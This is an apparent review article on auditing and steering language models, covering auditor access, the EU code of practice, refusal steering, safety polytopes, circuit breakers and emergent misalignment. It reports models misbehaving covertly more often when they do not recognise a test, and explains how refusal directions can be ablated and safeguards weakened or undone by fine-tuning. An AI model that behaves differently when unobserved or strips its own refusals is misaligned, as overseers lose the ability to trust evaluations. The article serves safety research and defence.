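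Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that a model's self-report is "at best a weak tamper-prone signal of behavior". They studied one trait, in medium-sized models making single decisions. Within those limits, an outside auditor has good reason to test a model's behavior instead of asking the model about it. But the results of one test may not carry over to another, since directions computed from choices in one of the two games kept only 7% of their effect in the other.

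### The dispute over auditors' access

Behavioural tests can mislead because a model may act differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) uses this problem as its main argument for giving outside evaluators more access. Apollo's researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3, which an evaluator who can only send messages could not have done. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

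This is an argument for access to written reasoning, but not yet for access to activations. Apollo bases its case for activations on signs that models recognize tests without writing so, and on Anthropic's experiments in suppressing the relevant directions. It asks that external evaluators get access to activations, unedited reasoning, fine-tuning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also wants them to have any steering tools that the developer's own evaluators use, unless the developer can show that the external evaluators don't need them. Apollo tests models for the leading AI companies, so it would benefit from these changes. In AuditBench, tools that work on a model's internals often did not help the auditing agent, which is a reason for some caution about how much the changes would achieve.

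Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that more access and time would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. They note that Apollo and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Developers worry about theft and about losing trade secrets. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists risks including theft of the model, tampering, stolen passwords and access that continues after an evaluation has ended. The project was supported by Google and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Government spies could exploit any of these risks. Even limited access can reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who sees the probabilities of a model's next words may be able to work out the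 model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and supervising them takes up the developer's staff time.

These objections are strongest against handing over a model's weights and weaker against an arrangement that Charnock and colleagues favour, in which evaluators run selected internal tools through an interface without holding the weights. An auditor could, for instance, submit contrast pairs and receive only their projections onto a direction. Steering is harder to accommodate because the auditor needs permission to change activations, and such changes could also disable the model's refusals. Other safeguards include temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and secure rooms at the developer's offices. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) describes on-site evaluation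 as the preferred solution but one that is currently unfeasible. Cryptographic methods that would protect the model's secrets are still too slow for routine use on large models.

### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the most detailed official text on this question (GPAI means general-purpose AI). The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code's evaluation rules apply to models that pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.

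Under the code, evaluators must have "adequate access" to the model. This includes activations, gradients (which show how small internal changes would affect the output), raw output scores, written reasoning and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, but only "as appropriate". The developer must consider the security risks of this access and protect against them. The code considers at least 20 business days suitable for most evaluations.

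Developers must also bring in independent external evaluators and give them adequate access on the same terms. Developers are exempt if the new model is similar to, and no riskier than, one already accepted as safe, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. External evaluators need suitable security measures and must agree to protect any confidential information they receive. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and the model's answers without permission.

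Whether an outside auditor can demand activations depends on how the code's word "appropriate" is interpreted. The code defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but does not specify which kind of access fits each category. Charnock and colleagues match black-box access to best practice, limited access to internals to the state of the art, and full white-box access to the innovative category. Apollo argues that state-of-the-art tests of whether people could lose control of a model already need white-box access, and wants official guidelines to include this. Part of the disagreement is over terms, since Charnock and colleagues count access to some activations as limited access. Still, a developer that offers only a chat interface and one that lets evaluators read activations could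 both claim to follow the code.

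## Steering a model's output by changing its internal states

Anyone with full access to a model, such as its developer or someone who has downloaded an open model, can change its activations as well as read them. Some steering methods change activations while the model generates text, without changing its weights. Others work during training, so the change remains when the model runs normally.

### Adding, amplifying and removing a direction

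Addition (h′ = h + cd) and ablation work as in the 2023 experiments by Zou and colleagues. Addition gives every text the same push along the direction d. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, use a factor a to remove only part of what lies along d, or to strengthen it:

- Partial ablation: h′ = h − a(h · d)d
- Amplification: h′ = h + a(h · d)d

Ablation with a = 0.5 removes half of the activation's component along d, and with a = 1 it removes all of it. Addition can introduce a concept that is absent from the activation, but amplification cannot, because it changes nothing when h · d is 0.

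Suppose each activation is a vector of two numbers, the refusal direction is d = (0.6, 0.8), and the model refuses any request whose activation has a projection onto d above 5. The first row of the table shows a harmful request and a harmless one, and the model would answer both.

| Operation | Harmful request | Projection | Harmless request | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.6 | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
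| Addition, c = 5 | (6, 5) | 7.6 | (4, 6) | 7.2 |
| Amplification, a = 1 | (4.56, 3.08) | 5.2 | (2.32, 3.76) | 4.4 |
| Ablation, a = 1 | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 | (−0.32, 0.24) | 0 |
| Addition on a condition | (6, 5) | 7.6 | (1, 2) | 2.2 |

Adding the direction makes the model refuse both the harmful and the harmless request. Amplifying it separates the two here, but only because the harmful request started with a slightly larger projection. Anyone who can strengthen a safety-related direction can also weaken it.

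### Steering only when a condition is met

The last row of the table uses conditional activation steering (CAST), a method from Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. It needs two vectors. The condition vector c identifies the kind of request, and the behaviour vector v changes the answer:

h′ = h + αv if s(h) > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

Here α is the strength, θ is a threshold and s(h) is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, which equals |h · c| / (|h| |c|), the absolute value of the cosine similarity between h and c. In the example, if c is (1, 0) and θ is 0.7, the harmful request has a similarity of 0.95, which triggers the push, and the harmless one has 0.45, which does not. Because s(h) ignores the sign, an activation at (−3, −1) would also trigger the push.

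To compute the refusal vector, the researchers combined each of 100 harmless instructions with 100 openings typical of a refusal or of a compliant answer. For the condition vector, they used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and an equal number of ordinary instructions from Alpaca. An automated search then chose the layer, the similarity threshold and whether to apply the refusal vector above or below that threshold. For the chatbot Hermes 2 Pro, it chose layer 7 and a similarity below 0.048. The harmful prompts were therefore less aligned with the "harmful" vector than the ordinary ones, so anyone relying on the vector's name would have wrongly applied the refusal vector above the threshold.

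| Model | Harmful refused, before → after | Harmless refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained to refuse, refused 76.2% of the same harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. Adding the refusal vector without a condition increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, as did the harmless training prompts, so the low rates in the last column are good evidence about everyday requests but much weaker evidence about innocent questions on dangerous subjects.

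A developer can also combine conditions, for instance to make the model refuse a request if it involves hate speech or asks for legal advice. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one subject, which could suit a health assistant. This restriction also worked on subjects that were not in the training data, such as gambling, and it worked better when the permitted subject was very different from the others. Rules that add refusals for some subjects and remove them for others can interfere with each other.

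Later methods vary the steering instead of just switching it on or off. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), AdaSteer adjusts the strength to each input, and AlphaSteer learns a change to the internal states that depends on the input and is constrained to leave harmless requests unaffected. ALTSTEER itself also steers the model towards offering a constructive alternative after it refuses.

### How hard to push, and at which layer

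A weak push may do nothing, and a strong one can ruin the text. The geometry suggests why. Take an activation of length 10 at right angles to d. After the addition, its cosine similarity with its old self is

10 / √(100 + c²)

which is 0.89 for c = 5, 0.71 for c = 10 and 0.32 for c = 30. Layers usually rescale an activation to a standard size before they use it, so a large push shrinks everything else in it, including the subject of the text, its grammar and what the model has already written. The next word then depends mostly on d, whatever the sentence needs, and the model may repeat itself or write nonsense. Such an activation may also lie far from any that arose in training, where nothing taught the later layers to handle it.

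There is no standard safe strength for steering. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering A Case Study in Mitigating Social Biases* reports a "sweet spot" for 29 features from a sparse autoencoder, between steering factors of −5 and 5, where the model's accuracy on medical questions hardly changed. That range doesn't apply to vectors computed in another way. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted directions for flattery and for hallucination (making things up) from three models at a strength of 3. Coherence scores stayed above 89%, except when the hallucination direction was subtracted from Llama-3.1-8B, where they fell to 40%.

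Glass and colleagues had similar trouble when they amplified a direction for short answers. In early tests, a strength of a = 1 at every layer produced broken text. They therefore ran a search for a set of strengths, one per layer, that shortened the answers while changing the model's next-word probabilities as little as possible.

The choice of layer matters because a vector added at one layer stays in the residual stream, where every later layer can use it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested how long the steering effect depends on the vector by adding it at the usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. In all 14 cases, the subtraction cancelled the effect unless it came late in the network, at blocks 22–24 in Qwen or 18–25 in Llama. Evidently, the effect does not immediately become independent of the added vector. A vector added near the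 end would leave few layers to act on it, while one added near the beginning may come before the model has formed the relevant concept.

### The safety polytope

CAST pushes an activation by a fixed amount in a fixed direction. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) introduces SaP, short for safety polytope, which moves an activation only as far as necessary to bring it back into a region the method has learned to treat as safe. The region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides.

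In two dimensions, suppose the safe region is everything that satisfies two conditions:

x ≤ 4 and x + 2y ≤ 10

The activation (2, 3) satisfies both, so the method leaves it unchanged. The activation (3, 5) satisfies the first but not the second, since 3 + 10 = 13. SaP searches for the safe point that needs the smallest total change in the coordinates, which here is (3, 3.5). This lowers y by 1.5, whereas changing only x would mean lowering it by 3.

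The real method has three steps:

1. Learn the boundaries. A small layer called the concept encoder turns an activation h into a list of features f, most of them zero. Each side k of the polytope is a condition φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ. Training adjusts the weights φₖ and limits ξₖ so that every safe example satisfies all the conditions with some margin and every unsafe example breaks the one assigned to it.
2. Detect a crossing. As the model writes, the method checks the activation at one layer against every condition.
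3. Move the activation back. If a condition fails, an optimization finds a nearby activation that satisfies them all, and the model chooses its next token from there.

The labels mark each text only as safe or unsafe, but some sides still came to specialize. One responded mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying, which a single direction for harm could not have distinguished.

For each of three models, the researchers trained a polytope on the three types of attack that worked best against that model. They then tested the polytope on nine types of attack, including new examples of those three.

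| Model | Successful attacks, before → after | MMLU accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% → 0.3% | 45.8% → 45.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% → 3.3% | 63.4% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% → 11.8% | 52.7% → 52.7% |

The polytope's learned boundaries seem to matter more for steering than for detection. An ordinary neural network classifier of the same size classified texts more accurately than the polytope on all three models (97.3% against 91.2% for Llama2), but steering with it protected the models less well. A polytope with about 20 sides was enough for Llama2, while the other two models continued to improve up to about 30 sides.

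Making Ministral refuse whenever the polytope detected a crossing cut its MMLU accuracy from 63.4% to 28.5%. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, the polytope must have flagged about 55% of the harmless exam questions that Ministral would have got right. Moving the activations back instead left accuracy almost unchanged, so the corrections on these questions must have been small or irrelevant to the answer.

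Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SaP can make Ministral write incoherent text under many attacks. An incoherent answer normally counts as a failed attack, so some of the fall from 55.8% to 3.3% may reflect broken output rather than sensible refusals. SaP also has to check every token and solve a small optimization problem whenever a condition fails, while a fixed push requires neither step.

### Circuit breakers

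A developer can instead train the model so that harmful text no longer produces usable activations. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, did this with small additional weight matrices and two sets of texts, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations. Training minimizes a weighted sum of two quantities:

- On harmful answers: max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))
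- On ordinary conversations: |h_old − h_new|

Here h_old is the original model's activation and h_new is the activation of the model in training. The first quantity falls to zero once the two activations are at right angles. For example, a harmful activation at (3, 1) might move to (−1, 3), where later layers can no longer use it as before. The second quantity keeps all other activations in place. Training begins with all the weight on the first quantity and ends with equal weight on both.

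If the method works, an attacker who gets past the model's refusal still gets no useful answer, because the method disrupts the model's activations when it starts to write a harmful one. The training needs examples of harmful answers, but not a list of the attacks that might produce them.

Across ten settings, nine of them attacks, circuit breakers reduced average compliance with harmful requests from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B. One of the attacks used steering, changing the model's activations to prevent refusal. It succeeded 91.2% of the time on the original Llama and 8.7% of the time on the version with circuit breakers. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell by less than 0.1 on a ten-point scale. But in real user conversations, the share of requests that Llama wrongly refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

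A monitor did nearly as well as circuit breakers in some comparisons. The team trained probes on the same texts and stopped the answer whenever a probe flagged it, setting the threshold so that wrongful refusals were about as common as with circuit breakers. Across five of the settings, Llama's harmful compliance averaged 6.8% with a small neural network as the probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. But the attackers did not know about the probes, so these results probably overstate how well the probes work.

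Later results for circuit breakers are less favourable. In *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), they raised the share of safe answers from 44% to 74% in Mistral but lowered it from 84% to 65% in a Llama 3 model, on 100 prompts from an automated attack. That paper promotes a rival method. It may also have tested a different version of circuit breakers, because it describes them as mapping inputs to a refusal direction, which the 2024 training does not do. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that the circuit-breaker Llama model released in 2024 scored 0.76 higher on MT-Bench than the original model, an unexplained anomaly, whereas a model retrained from the official recipe scored 0.18 lower.

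The training goal rewards the model for changing its harmful activations, but *Training with Honeypots* (2026) warns that a model may do this without becoming much less likely to write the harmful words. The paper therefore adds a direct limit on the probability of those words.

### Steering during training to prevent a trait

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code also began to suggest self-harm and express racist views in unrelated conversations. They called this emergent misalignment. The problem worries companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because the training data may look harmless.

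Runjin Chen and coauthors proposed a remedy in 2025 based on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as evil, flattery or hallucination. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes how to compute the vector for evil. The model answers the same questions when instructed to be evil and when instructed to be helpful, and a second model discards answers that don't fit their instruction. The vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups of answers.

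One could subtract this vector whenever the model runs. Preventative steering does the opposite and adds it during fine-tuning:

h′ = h + αe

Suppose the model's activations have a projection of 1 on the evil direction, and the training answers are most likely when it is 6. Ordinary training adjusts the weights until the projection reaches 6. If the researcher adds 5 throughout training, the projection is already 6, so training does not adjust the weights to raise it. When the researcher stops adding the vector, the projection returns to 1. If the researcher added 8 instead, training would adjust the weights to lower the projection by 3, leaving it at −2 once the vector was removed.

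Kaczér and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with four sets of subtly harmful answers. They then asked each model 24 general questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. They also asked questions on the topic of the training data.

| Training data | Misaligned answers to general questions, without → with steering | Misaligned answers on the training topic, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|
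| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.1% | 51.6% → 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% → 1.0% | 22.7% → 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% → 0.2% | 51.7% → 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% → 1.8% | 16.8% → 6.2% |

On general questions, misalignment fell by an average of 96.6%, and the answers became more coherent. The last column shows that steering often also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. That is welcome when the data are harmful, but a company selling fine-tuning wants customers' models to learn what is in their data. On harmless tasks there was no such problem. Accuracy on questions in Faroese even rose from 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 48.8% with steering. (Most of these scores come from single training runs.)

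The method failed in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. On school mathematics, ordinary training raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added at a strength of 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38%. This is probably because the model has to write its own practice answers while the vector distorts them. Mixing 5% of carefully selected safe examples into the training data reduced general misalignment almost as much, by 94.3%, without this problem. *VSPO* (2026) does use steering in reinforcement learning, but to vary the practice answers so that training can reinforce the wanted ones.

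Tang and colleagues set the method a harder task by using training data that directly displayed the unwanted trait. Without steering, fine-tuning raised the models' scores for flattery and hallucination from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest preventative steering, flattery still scored between 28% and 76%, depending on the model, and hallucination between 70% and 95%. The method may be better at stopping a trait from spreading beyond the training data than at stopping a model from learning what the data plainly teach. (It also changed how often the models refused harmful requests.)

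Other researchers constrain training instead of adding a vector. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified a small set of internal features that control the misaligned behaviour, then penalized any strengthening of them during fine-tuning. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of training data.

### The geometry of personality

These methods assume that an evil direction computed before fine-tuning still represents the same trait afterwards. *Intrinsic Guardrails* (Aneja, Mittal et al., 2026) examined this assumption by mapping personality traits in models' activations, including psychology's Big Five, the Dark Triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), and traits often studied in language models, such as flattery. The directions were arranged very similarly in ordinary models and in copies that harmful fine-tuning had corrupted.

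They then intervened on the evil direction and on a new one, the semantic valence vector, which separates socially good from socially bad. Ablating these directions raised misalignment above 40%, and amplifying them reduced it to below 3%. The formulas at the start of this section suggest why removing an evil direction could make a model worse. If a well-behaved model has a projection of −2 on the evil direction, ablation raises it to 0, which removes the model's leaning towards good. Amplification with a = 1 lowers the projection to −4.

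Vectors computed from a model before its harmful fine-tuning also controlled misalignment afterwards without adjustment, so a developer could compute them once and reuse them. Aneja and colleagues conclude that harmful fine-tuning does not overwrite the model's representation of personality. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that, in the open model Apertus-8B, vectors from very early in training could still steer the finished chatbot.

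Two other experiments support the view that such directions cause the misbehaviour. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took a direction from a misaligned version of Qwen2.5-32B and transplanted it into a model that shared only its early training. The second model then gave misaligned answers about 2.8% of the time. They also found that whether fine-tuning uses the direction depends on the training method, so a defence built around it may not cover every case. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identifies features that made misaligned models behave well again when strengthened. Several of these features relate to answering questions or giving advice.

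*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, uses overlap between features to explain why training on bad code affects an evil direction. When training strengthens one feature, it also strengthens others that point in similar directions, and some of these may be harmful. Using this geometry to filter the training data reduced emergent misalignment by 34.5%, which supports the explanation but leaves most of the misalignment unexplained.

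### Whether steering survives later training

A developer who releases an open model cannot make its users add a vector every time they run it, but can build some kinds of steering into the weights. Each layer computes its contribution to the activations by multiplying a list of numbers z by a weight matrix W. Replacing W with

W′ = W − a d dᵀW

removes the same share a of everything the layer would have written along d. Amplification works the same way with a plus sign. Addition cannot be built into W like this, because its push doesn't depend on z.

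Users often fine-tune open models, so Glass and colleagues tested how this affects built-in steering. In five chatbots with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they ablated refusal in one experiment and amplified brevity in another. They then trained the models further on ordinary data in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to imitate example answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewarded answers that a model of human preferences rated highly.

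| Average over five models | Original | Steered | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

They measured how much of the steering survived as

preservation = (original − fine-tuned) / (original − steered)

For refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, where the rates were 96%, 51% and 1%, this gives (96 − 51) / (96 − 1) = 0.47. On average, refusal ablation lost 69% of its effect in supervised fine-tuning and 2% in RLHF, while brevity steering lost 27% and 0%. Results varied widely between models. After supervised fine-tuning, SOLAR-10.7B returned completely to its original behaviour on both measures, while two Llama models gave even shorter answers than before. The two kinds of training used different data, so the results do not show that RLHF generally preserves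 steering better. The better explanation is that the steering weakened where the training examples worked against it, and very few such examples were enough.

Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the change in the weights, even in models that had started refusing again, so those models must have recovered their refusals in some other way. An auditor who inspected the weights would find the steering in place and could wrongly conclude that it still worked. Glass and colleagues therefore recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training. They prefer to steer the model while it runs, if the developer controls how it runs, because the developer can then recompute the vector after each round of training.

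The safety experiment removed a safeguard, and fine-tuning brought back a behaviour the models had already learned. A safeguard added by steering might last longer or wear off sooner. The brevity results give some reason to expect it to last as long as the new training data does not contradict it.

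## Why changing one meaning changes others

A developer who steers a chatbot to flatter users less may also make it colder, because the model's directions for flattery and warmth overlap. Some directions overlap only because the model represents many concepts with a few thousand numbers. Others overlap because the concepts are related. For example, people tend to call the same things good, kind and beautiful.

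### Evaluation, potency and activity

In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as warm-cold, soft-hard and ugly-beautiful. The ratings were highly redundant. Things that people call soft they also tend to call kind, and things they call strong they tend to call big. Three underlying dimensions could replace dozens of scales with surprisingly little loss of information:

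- Evaluation: how good or bad something is.
- Potency: how strong or weak it is.
- Activity: how active or passive it is.

A puppy, for instance, is good, weak and active. Researchers found the same three dimensions in many countries, which led some to think they may be universal.

Kozlowski and colleagues looked for this structure in the Gemma 3 models, using the 28 antonym axes and 301 words that they had compared with survey ratings. In a PCA of the words' scores on the 28 axes, the top three components captured 40–55% of the variance. They would capture only about 11% if the axes were unrelated, so scores on different axes are substantially correlated. But three components still miss roughly half of the variation among the words, and they captured more of the variance in the survey ratings than in the models' scores.

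The words at the two ends of each component show what it measures:

| Component | Survey ratings | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "fraud", "thief" / "graceful", "peace" | bad-good is the strongest axis |
| 2 | "lazy", "soft" / "sword", "army" | "plain", "slow" / "spicy", "fiery" |
| 3 | "plain", "chair" / "tornado", "puppies" | "calm", "slow" / "rapid", "danger" |

Evaluation and activity appear in both columns. The models' second component is closer to vividness than to potency, so the models match psychology well on two of the three dimensions.

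The axes also overlap. In Gemma 3 12B, many pairs are nearly orthogonal, but many others have cosine similarities between 0.1 and 0.3, while two random directions in 4,000 dimensions would rarely exceed 0.03. The pairs that overlap are mostly the ones people treat as related. The cosines correlate at 0.76 with the corresponding correlations in the survey, which would not happen if the axes were packed into the space at random.

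### How far a push along one axis moves another

Let b be the direction for beauty and k the direction for kindness, both of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Steering towards beauty with a strength of 2 gives

h′ = h + 2b

and the new projection onto kindness is

h′ · k = h · k + 2(b · k) = h · k + 1.2

Suppose the axes for beauty and kindness have a cosine of 0.6. Pushing a representation by 2 along the beauty axis raises beauty by 2 and also raises kindness by 1.2. In general, the off-target change is the strength of the push times the cosine, so the other property falls if the cosine is negative and stays the same if it is 0. A cosine of 0.6 is high for these axes. At a more typical 0.2, kindness would rise by 0.4.

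This is a statement about projections, and the model's answers may not change in the same proportion. Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether they do by altering single words. They took the embedding of a word such as "winter", added a push towards "beautiful" equal to 35% of the embedding's length, and rescaled the result to the original length. They then asked the model whether it associates "winter" more with "kind" or with "cruel", and compared the probabilities of the two answers before and after the change. To reduce noise, they averaged over ten pairs of antonyms and both orders of the options. Pushing "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model associate it more with "kind".

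They repeated this for every pair of axes. The average off-target effect grew roughly linearly with the cosine, as the formula predicts. The effect was largest in the smallest model (1 billion parameters), where moving along one axis in the most closely aligned pairs shifted answers on the other by about 10 percentage points. The relationship was also clear in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions and in Llama and Qwen models.

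*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* also tested this, using activations instead of word embeddings. It compared 14 directions for the same concept, either truthfulness or sentiment. It predicted how well each would steer by multiplying the measured effect of one reference direction by the other direction's cosine with the reference, then adjusting for how strongly each could be applied within the same limit on side effects. The predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.91 or more in all six combinations of model and concept, but their exact values were less reliable. For sentiment in Qwen, one direction worked 1.51 times as well as the reference, while the prediction was 1.19.

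So the cosine is a good guide when both directions concern the same concept, or when we only want to know how a model associates a word. Safety work usually involves the harder case of behaviour in whole conversations.

### Removing the shared part

The obvious fix is to subtract b's component along k before steering. With a cosine of 0.6, this leaves b − 0.6k, which is perpendicular to k and has length 0.8.

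| Push | Length | Change in beauty | Change in kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2b | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2(b − 0.6k) | 1.6 | 1.28 | 0 |
| 3.125(b − 0.6k) | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |

The same push now moves beauty by only 1.28, because 36% of the original effect came from the part shared with kindness. Restoring the full effect takes a push 25% longer than the original. If the cosine between beauty and kindness were 0.87, the push would have to be about twice as long as the original, and long pushes ruin a model's text.

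The larger problem is that the subtraction treats all overlap as contamination. If the examples of beauty happened to feature kind people, removing kindness makes the direction more accurate. But if being kind is part of what people mean by a beautiful character, removing it takes away some of the intended concept, and a longer push strengthens only what is left. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. Agreement with human ratings dropped under Park and colleagues' adjusted coordinates, which Kozlowski and colleagues take as a sign that the overlaps carry meaning. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart, who argued in the 1980s that overlapping representations let a network generalize what it learns about one concept to related ones, an ability it would lose if the concepts were forced apart.

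Personality traits are also hard to separate completely. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) computed directions for the Big Five traits and found that they share a low-dimensional subspace. In a follow-up on Llama and Mistral models, *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) compared looser and stricter ways of separating the traits. They concluded that the coupling between traits limits how independently each can be controlled.

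A gentler method is to leave the directions alone and adjust how far each push goes. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, describe each activation by one coordinate per trait and set each coordinate to a chosen value. They call this orthogonalizing, but changing the warmth coordinate still moves the activation along the original warmth direction, so their method does not subtract the shared part. They tried to make a model warm without being flattering, as one might want in a therapy chatbot, and counted how often it favoured the flattering or warm option in a set of questions:

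| Steering | Flattery | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less flattery | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, by simple addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, with set coordinates | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Setting the coordinates recovered 13 points of warmth without increasing flattery. Yet the model was still much less warm than before any steering, even though half of the intervention was meant to make it warmer. This may be partly because very few of the training examples' activations fell in the region for warm and unflattering answers, which makes it hard to steer towards that combination.

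Ogasawara and colleagues also tested traits from a set of AI risk questions. The directions for two of these traits, a desire for power and a willingness to coordinate with other AIs, have a cosine of 0.87. They measured how much the score for one trait varied as they changed the strength of another. For closely aligned pairs, their method cut this variation by 45% on average. Simple addition also caused some interference between short-sightedness and a desire for wealth, even though their directions are almost exactly orthogonal.

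### Side effects among safety behaviours

Conversations have many properties that nobody would think to define an axis for beforehand. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that measures how steering one part of a model's behaviour affects the rest. It has 17 datasets in seven categories: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviours such as flattery, reasoning, honesty about facts and opinions, and moral and political judgement. The researchers tested five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each intervention aimed to make the model comply with harmful requests, to reduce hallucination or to reduce bias.

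They summarize the side effects as

entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

over all the datasets outside the steered category. If four scores changed by 3, −4, 0 and 0 points, the entanglement would be √(25/4) = 2.5. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also means that an improvement counts as much as a deterioration. The measure shows how much else changed, and one has to look at the individual scores to see whether the change was bad.

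Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, whichever aim the researchers pursued. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%. Reasoning hardly changed, and its entanglement was always below 2 points. Many steering studies could therefore miss side effects, because they check for them by testing knowledge or reasoning, the abilities least likely to suffer.

The direction of a side effect often depended on the model. Steering against one kind of hallucination, in which an answer contradicts the text the user supplied, moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering towards compliance with harmful requests made Llama more openly biased and severely damaged its moral judgement, but had a negligible effect on both in Qwen. Side effects also depended on the method, as two methods aimed at the same kind of hallucination in Llama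 had opposite effects on another kind. A developer therefore can't rely on results from a different model or method to predict the side effects of reducing hallucination.

Rejecting any direction that greatly changed the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary instructions helped limit entanglement, which often more than doubled without this check. Steering only when a condition is met, as CAST does, usually kept the intended effect while reducing the side effects. This did not hold for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the condition. Llama also became more willing to answer harmful requests even when the steering against hallucination was conditional.

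### Fewer needless refusals, weaker resistance to attacks

Chatbots sometimes refuse to answer harmless questions, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A developer might use steering to reduce this over-refusal, but would want to do so without making the chatbot answer dangerous questions. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five steering methods for reducing over-refusal on four chatbots. They checked whether the chatbots kept their general abilities, still refused plainly harmful requests, and still refused those requests when an attacker added a jailbreak prompt.

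One of the methods, the repair described above, computes one direction for over-refusal and another for justified refusal, removes the part of the first that overlaps with the second, and ablates the remainder. This method should have been safe if the overlap between the two directions were the only problem.

| Model | Harmless but suspicious requests answered | Knowledge test (MMLU) | Safe answers to harmful requests | Safe answers under attack |
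|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 93% | 55% → 54% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 91% | 62% → 60% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 96% | 49% → 51% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 72% | 29% → 29% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

The method succeeded on the measures in the first three columns of results, but the last column shows that it made all four models easier to attack. The other four methods had the same flaw, even though Goyal and Daumé had included harmful requests with refusals among the examples used to compute their directions. In the larger Llama, the share of safe answers under attack fell by 19 to 30 percentage points, depending on the method.

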